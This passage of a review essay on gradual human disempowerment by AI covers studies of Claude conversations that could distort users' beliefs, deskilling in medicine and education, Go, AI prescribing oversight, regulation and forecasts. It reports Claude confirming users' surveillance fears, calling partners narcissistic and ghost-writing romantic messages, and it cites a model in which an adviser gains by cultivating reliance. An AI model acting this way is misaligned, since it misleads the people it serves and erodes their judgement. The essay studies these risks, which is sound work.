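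Even the most common severe kind therefore appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". In others it called people's partners toxic or narcissistic, or wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate and severe cases together made up under 1% of conversations about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

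"Potential" means that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what she understands about her illness, so the potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a user who asks Claude whether her boyfriend's behaviour is acceptable and gets a wise answer may still count as having handed over a value judgement.

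The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell what the user did next, whether she also asked a friend, or what she would have decided without Claude. They found signs of actual distortion only when users mentioned them. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so the true rates are probably higher. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe.

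Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took months, and the people who give ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will click to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

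Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. They also approved more often when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers use such preferences in training. The researchers also used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented prompts. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. Training on approval may therefore not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to solve it.

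Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how approval could still become a trap over a long relationship. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. After each exchange,

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the exchange builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts by ignoring the advice will follow it 60% of the time after ten exchanges and 82% after thirty. Oberman proves that if people reward an adviser with approval at every exchange, cultivating reliance eventually pays better than simply answering. In his example it doesn't pay in sessions of fifteen rounds, but it does in sessions of sixteen. This is a result about an assumed person, who either obeys the advice or ignores it. Real people also use advice to form plans of their own,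 which the model leaves out.

### Doctors with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

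Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it, which is more plausible than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience forgetting within three months how to recognise a growth.

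A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
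| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group did detectably worse afterwards, although some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may look less carefully while help is available and recover when it is removed. This is reassuring about their underlying ability, but hospitals that adopt AI don't usually plan to remove it, and their patients need doctors who can cope when it fails. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, as saying there is no established solution to deskilling.

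AI may also help people acquire a skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

Doctors don't always defer to AI when they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Yet in other experiments, wrong advice from AI misled doctors, including some trained in its limits. In both cases, doctors failed to judge when to trust the AI, and people need some skill of their own to judge that.

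### Students who never learn

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than a control group while practising mathematics, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that guided students through problems largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

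Using AI can worsen people's unaided performance within a quarter of an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had some adults solve fraction problems with an AI assistant and others without one. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, the researchers then took the assistant away and set three more problems. People who had started with the assistant solved 71% of these, while the others solved 77%. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a similar drop.

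The damage seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and the few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The groups hadn't differed significantly in skill or persistence on three easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so the researchers don't treat the gap as proof that asking for answers caused the damage. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so what people lost was some practice and perhaps some patience. Neither this experiment nor Bastani's shows how long such effects last.

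The evidence on writing and critical thinking is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. This may only mean that they did less of the writing. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out, reporting less effort is different from losing the ability. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which Sharma and colleagues cite, bears more directly on judgement. When people wrote with an AI that favoured one side of a question, their texts moved towards that side.

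Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave three different answers:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. The strongest students gained most. Google DeepMind reported this in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*.
- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that the learning website Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, much like its gains without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
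- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, which compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors.

These effects are large enough to matter. In a class of 100, a rise of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from 50th from the bottom to about 60th, and a fall of 0.37 would move her to about 36th. The trials differ in country, age, subject and software, so comparing them can't establish why their results differ. One plausible reason is that a teacher in Sierra Leone decided what students used the tutor for, whereas a university student with a deadline could use it to avoid the work. Google was also evaluating its own product. Nobody yet knows whether AI tutors in general make students more or less capable.

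### What happened to chess and Go

Chess and Go players have had machines better than them for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary machines won a tournament open to any team of people and computers. Then the programs improved until human help added almost nothing. But people kept playing one another, and got better. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used a chess program to check more than 24,000 professional games and found that players were reaching their best at younger ages than before. They think digital training may have helped.

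Go, a board game about surrounding territory, offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used another program, KataGo, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's top move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move lost three points and scored 97. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years. After 2016 it rose sharply, and players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game.

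Memorising the machine's moves doesn't account for all of the Go players' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The results show only that the average move improved. The essayist Karlsson at first took them to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the past, but he corrected himself.

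Professional Go players apparently needed to see more than an AI's moves to learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found no meaningful improvement in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see only the moves it made. Their play improved after October 2017, when free programs let them see how an AI rated each position and how it would answer moves they were considering. Like the tutor that guided students through problems, these programs helped players think through their own ideas.

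Go lost some variety after AI. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues counted how often each opening pattern, the first eight moves in a corner, appeared in almost 70,000 professional games. For years the four most popular patterns had made up 8% to 13% of openings, but after AI they reached 37%. The best players converged most. Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later, less predictable part of the game. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, now matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That alone is poor evidence of copying, because professionals as far back as 1950 matched the Go program KataGo about as often in the first 60 moves.

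Go players had unusually good reasons to stay skilled. Tournaments forbid AI help during games, so players who relied on it at home would lose in public. The goal of the game is also fixed, so players don't need AI to tell them what is worth pursuing. An office worker with a report due has neither protection. Her employer usually wants the report and won't test whether she could have written it alone.

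### When an institution delegates

Institutions can decide how much judgement to hand over to AI and put the terms in writing. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions in Utah for nearly 200 common medicines.

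This delegation is cautious. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so its mistakes should rarely be serious, and physicians relax their supervision only as they gain experience with it. But the number of patients is small. If the AI made no serious mistakes with 100 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne treatments but not for a drug that can kill.

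Checking may be hardest in the final stage. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and a physician reviews 20 a week, she will find a mistake about once every ten weeks, and may stop expecting to find any. The Polish doctors' attention may have lapsed in a similar way. Utah could test for this by adding a few deliberate errors to the sample and counting how many the physicians catch.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, are trying to make sure researchers still understand their work when they use AI. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use as much AI as they like, but each author can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.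 Even with these rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

A video is weak proof, because someone can read aloud a script written by an AI. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take far more of the reviewers' time. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from theory faculty that applies the same idea to hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Such rules, like Go tournaments, give people a reason to keep a skill they no longer need to produce their work.

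### From individuals to society

Individual losses of skill and judgement can occur without a society-wide loss of influence, and vice versa. Drivers who can't read a map can still vote out a council that neglects the roads. People who all think clearly and write their own letters could still have no say over their town's automated food supply. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much distortion of individual judgement.

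They do suggest how one might lead to the other. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members let the AI make the value judgements, a growing amount of important work could carry a person's name without reflecting what that person cares about.

When many people consult the same AI model, its biases can add up to a danger that ratings of single conversations would miss. Friends and newspapers also give bad advice, but their biases differ, so their errors partly cancel out. If ten million voters asked the same model about a referendum and its slight bias changed one mind in a hundred, 100,000 votes would move in the same direction, although no single conversation would seem more than mildly biased. Go openings have narrowed in a similar but harmless way, because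 many players follow the same adviser, each for a good reason.

To learn whether people are losing control of institutions, researchers would have to study the institutions themselves. They could record how often the people who check an AI overrule it, how often they are right to do so, and whether anyone acts on their objections. Utah's physicians could soon supply such figures for acne cases, but so far nobody has them for a ministry or a bank.

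## Could a loss of control be noticed and reversed?

A ministry that keeps no record of how often its staff overrule its AI could hand most of its judgement over to the AI without anyone realising. To reverse such a loss, people would have to notice it, want to stop it, act together, and still have enough leverage to succeed. For example, if an automated system supplied a town's food, residents would have to notice that the last local wholesalers were closing and want to prevent it. They would then have to agree on a way to keep a few open, probably by paying more for food, while someone in the town still knew the trade.

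### Why people might not notice

Someone who can't find work knows it, and voters can often tell when their votes have stopped changing anything. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is different because it shapes what people want. If AI changes a culture, people will judge the change by what they now want and may feel no loss. Suppose children grow up with AI companions that never lose patience, and as adults find human friends tiring. Their grandparents might think this sad, but the children would prefer their AI companions.

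Besides producing and selecting most of what people read and watch, AI systems could replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. Sahoo considers this replacement the most profound change.

This argument is almost impossible to refute, because complaints about AI's effect on culture count as evidence of harm, and a lack of complaints could count as evidence of deeper harm. Values also change without anyone taking control of them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, yet few people who hold it would want to give it up. A fairer test is whether people still endorse a change once they know how it came about. Cultures also change at different speeds, so outsiders and older people can often notice changes that those living through them miss.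 This protection would weaken if everyone used the same few AI models.

People may also be too busy with emergencies to notice a loss of control. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible crises draw attention away from slow ones. News and social media favour whatever is urgent and upsetting, so ministers move money and staff towards it. An economist who could have spotted a slow problem spends her time on emergencies and eventually leaves. After enough crises, the ministry has nobody who could recognise the slow problem, and hiring someone would mean taking money from the next emergency. AI also makes decisions faster than committees, so the committees look like a waste of time.

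In Sahoo's simulation, governments lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. Standard reforms, such as a register where people can challenge an AI's decisions, extend this to only 25 to 35 years. The figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on any real government, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. But real governments do let their emergency reserves run down, as many did with masks in the years before COVID.

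Davidson, by contrast, sees the slowness of the process as an advantage. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a sudden takeover might give no usable warning, whereas people could study a gradual loss as it happened and, with help from powerful AI, respond better than they could today. He adds that if it ever left everyone powerless, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix it. He therefore suggests leaving most work on the problem until later.

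However, while people are learning about a technology's harms, they can also become dependent on it. Governments acted on the ozone layer within about fifteen years of the first warnings, partly because industry could replace the chemicals without much disruption. They have known about climate change for longer and done less, because economies had come to depend on fossil fuels before the harm was clear. AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect.

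### What Americans say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

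Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the idea. This question is more informative than one that mentions no drawback, because people can then easily call something important. On powerful AI, 30% wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

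These answers don't show that people have noticed a gradual loss of control. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. People could gradually lose control without either happening.

People also do not always act on their worries. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that roughly one in four Americans used a chatbot every day. Each person's choice to use AI can be reasonable even if those choices together could lead people to lose control. In the AP-NORC survey, 10% had used AI to decide whom to vote for, or planned to do so. If many more did, voters would be relying on AI to choose the politicians who might restrain it.

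### The resistance that the theory leaves out

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that theories of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he objects that these theories include only feedback that makes the problem worse. For example, an AI company uses its profits to buy political influence, which brings it more profit. But feedback can also work against a trend. If the company's products put people out of work, those people may strike, protest or vote for a party that promises to restrain it. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly, and mostly to explain why AI policing would prevent it.

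Many historical examples support his view. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their living. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios can't require them to use it. Jedlička thinks such conflicts could grow because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it.

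AI could also divide people at home. Jedlička expects some people to respond to AI that watches or directs them with what psychologists call reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that feels threatened. Others will grow attached to it. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such robots may not want the robots to be restricted.

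Resistance could also start before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of a runaway advance in AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. When customers wrongly fear that a bank will fail, they can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction that machines will take over could instead prove false because it led people to stop them.

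Jedlička shows that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but not that opposition would succeed. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, and the machines remained in use. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and he warns against taking comfort from the societies that escaped such traps in the past, since AI may be different. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for years before a revolt that nobody had predicted. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how people might resist, so their disagreement with Jedlička is about whether resistance can outweigh competition.

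### What governments did in 2026

American lawmakers have begun to push back, mostly in the states. Their laws apply to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI:

| State | In force from | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
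| Illinois | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, describes New York's rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that no other state had required such audits.

The federal government moved faster and more forcefully. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, describes the steps it took and concludes that they amount to licensing in practice. In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models,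 which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

This is the best evidence so far that people can still reverse the release of an advanced AI system. A single department got the models withdrawn, and they stayed off the market for almost three weeks. But it shows control by officials more than by the public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing arrangement, so voters can't tell what officials ask of companies or whether they apply the same rules to all of them. The government could also use its power to withdraw dangerous models against a company that had offended the president.

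Congress could give this power a clearer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to start. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier pace. If AI kept improving that fast, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

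So the opposing feedback that Jedlička describes does exist. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor had not yet seen concrete federal action, but in June officials intervened over two companies' models. These measures deal mainly with dangerous models, though. An auditor might find that a model helps people make weapons, but no auditor would check under these laws whether a ministry that relies on AI still understands its budget.

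Many Americans also distrust the institutions they want to act. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. Opinion may also be dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Organised protest is still modest. Ortutay and Sanders' article pictures "a small group" of demonstrators outside New York City Hall in October.

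### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A company or country that paused alone could fall behind, so each could speed up even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

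This problem is worst in military competition, because falling behind could mean defeat. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed taking five years over a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. According to DefenseScoop, an internal memo sets a target of October 2027 for the command to be operating, about a year before the experts are due to finish.

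Commercial pressure to reduce human checking can be strong even when AI works well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of changes proposed per programmer doubled, and the firm didn't have to undo a larger share of them. This result makes it harder for a manager elsewhere to defend a slower process with more human checking, unless she can show that the checking prevents something worse than a faulty program.

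Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies will be in countries where people have the least influence. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, but finds some hope in this. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the US, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. If one country kept people in charge and still prospered, others could copy it, and people elsewhere could see what they had lost. That would help only if the cautious country didn't fall too far behind first.

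### The time to act

People's power to reverse a loss of control tends to shrink as the loss becomes easier to see. They still have a great deal of power in December 2026, because governments need their work and taxes, and officials can force a company to withdraw a model. If AI replaced most workers, soldiers and officials, the loss would be obvious, but most of that power would be gone. The main weakness in Davidson's case for waiting is that by the time everyone has an overwhelming reason to act, they may have too little power to do so.

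Acting early also has risks, because people would be guessing at a danger they don't yet understand. A badly designed law could protect the wrong jobs or give a government powers it never gives up. The most useful early steps are therefore those that preserve people's ability to act later, such as measuring human influence, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy.

### What could be measured

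Kulveit and colleagues propose separately tracking human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some of the necessary figures already exist, but others would require firms and ministries to keep new records.

| Indicator | Possible warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | It falls well below the usual 60% or so | Workers might own shares and gain as owners |
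| AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital | It rises while people's decisions direct less of it | Much of the income may still serve people |
| Share of major decisions with real human review | It falls, or each review gets shorter | Officials may count signatures as reviews |
| Human vetoes | People overrule AI less often than it makes mistakes | Better AI also needs fewer vetoes |
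| Complexity of new laws | Citizens and legislators can't follow them without AI | Laws were already hard to follow |

A review is real only if the reviewer has enough time and information to reach a different decision, and permission to act on it. An official who approves 200 cases in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each on average, which may be enough to decide on a parking permit but not whether to take a child into care.

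The rate at which officials overrule an AI means little without an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a separate check shows that an AI makes a mistake in 2% of benefit claims, and officials overrule it in 0.1%. Even if they are right every time they overrule it, they miss 19 mistakes in 20. A ministry that published only the 0.1% figure could present it as proof that its AI was excellent.

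Another useful test would be for the town to switch off the AI in its food supply once a year and record how long it took to get the shops working without it. If that time grew from an hour to a week, residents would know they were losing the ability to go back, even if the system worked well the rest of the year.

For culture, Sahoo proposes a single index, the weighted sum of four scores: how much of what people watch and read comes from humans, how much of it humans select, how much people deal with one another rather than with AI, and how varied the culture is. If the weights are equal and the scores are 60, 30, 80 and 70, the index is 60. If the score for human selection then falls to 10 while the last two rise to 90 and 80, the index is still 60, even though people have lost two thirds of their say in what reaches them.

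Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any one part falls by more than a set amount within a year. But this rule could miss the gradual loss it is meant to catch. If the limit were five points, a part could fall by four points every year and lose 40 in a decade without triggering a review. A fixed minimum, which Sahoo proposes for the diversity score, would help.

### Limits on what AI may decide

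Governments could require a person to make certain decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues support such limits but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, perhaps by paying someone to approve an AI's decisions without reviewing them. Sahoo openly accepts the drawbacks of such limits, and argues that some decisions should be slow because people who never deliberate forget how. Sahoo would also give agencies that work on long-term problems a budget that politicians couldn't cut in a crisis. This might well preserve expertise, but it would be hard to defend during an epidemic in which the money could save lives.

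Sahoo wants randomly chosen citizens to set binding rules for AI's role in culture, and companies to get approval before releasing any new kind of cultural AI. Such assemblies could represent people whom neither companies nor political parties listen to. But their members would come from a culture that AI might already have changed. They would also decide which stories, tutors and companions other people may use, so a government that influenced the assemblies would gain a powerful means of censorship.

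Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving each person an AI delegate that would argue for her interests as quickly as the institutions it dealt with could act. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell her which clause would cut her pension. Duvenaud doubts, however, that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising an effective protest. The delegate would also have to represent her faithfully, and she would have to know what she wants well enough to instruct it.

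### Taxes on AI

Governments get much of their money from taxes on work, so they would need a replacement if AI did most of it. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise. If L is the labour share, the limit as a fraction of national income is

L ÷ (1 + εL)

where ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but only about 4% when the labour share is 4.5%.

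One proposal is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. If the rate were 10% of the price, the government would collect 10 cents for every $1 a customer spent on tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad.

Enforcement would be harder. Models use some tokens for hidden reasoning that customers never see, and a company could underreport them. Irwin and colleagues propose having the cloud firms that run the models check the counts, and charging a standard rate when nobody can verify them. They admit that reliable outside checks don't exist yet, and that firms running free models on their own machines could avoid the tax altogether. Powerful countries might also object. The US threatened tariffs against European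 countries that taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurance company that replaced its clerks with AI would not be a final customer, so it would apparently pay nothing. The tax might then raise money without discouraging companies from replacing workers. If it raised a great deal, it could create the dependence on AI revenue that Irwin and colleagues warn about. Their answer is to pass the law while governments still have reason to care what citizens think.

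### Wider ownership

If people owned a large part of the AI economy, they could share in its growth without relying on wages. Irwin and colleagues mention that public investment funds and running AI as a public utility could supplement their tax. A fund like Norway's could buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend.

If a public fund owned a fifth of every AI company, citizens would receive income from the shares but have little control over what the companies do. The fund's managers would cast the votes, and most citizens would have no more say than they have in their pension funds now. The government would also have a conflict of interest. A minister deciding whether to restrict a profitable AI system would know that the restriction might reduce every voter's dividend. An independent regulator would help, as would a limit on spending from the fund, like Norway's.

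Like the other remedies, this one gets harder with delay. The machine economy in the earlier example grows by 20% a year, so its output is about six times as large after ten years. A public fund that waited that long might have to pay roughly six times as much for the same share.

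## What the forecasts say and how earlier ones fared

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to set up a public fund, a tax or a new kind of audit, and forecasters disagree by decades about how fast it will improve. Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do by some date, and a few are about economic growth. Hardly any cover whether people will still be able to choose their own future.

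### When AI will match the best people

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate its own development and surpass people by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but put most of the probability on later years. On 10 November 2026, their research group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would do better with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

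Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed its forecast dates, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A model that gave such low odds to something that happened within three months is probably wrong somewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

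They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

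The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but much of the evidence for them comes from one company, so a mistake in its figures could shift several dates at once. There is also reason to doubt the earliest date, which comes from the model that had just failed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings on AI that helps with AI research but thinks people have read too much into them. People who expect slower progress mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because other fields may lack the data it would need to learn from. METR's report has no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

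The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'*, a Defense One article by Croxton (2026).

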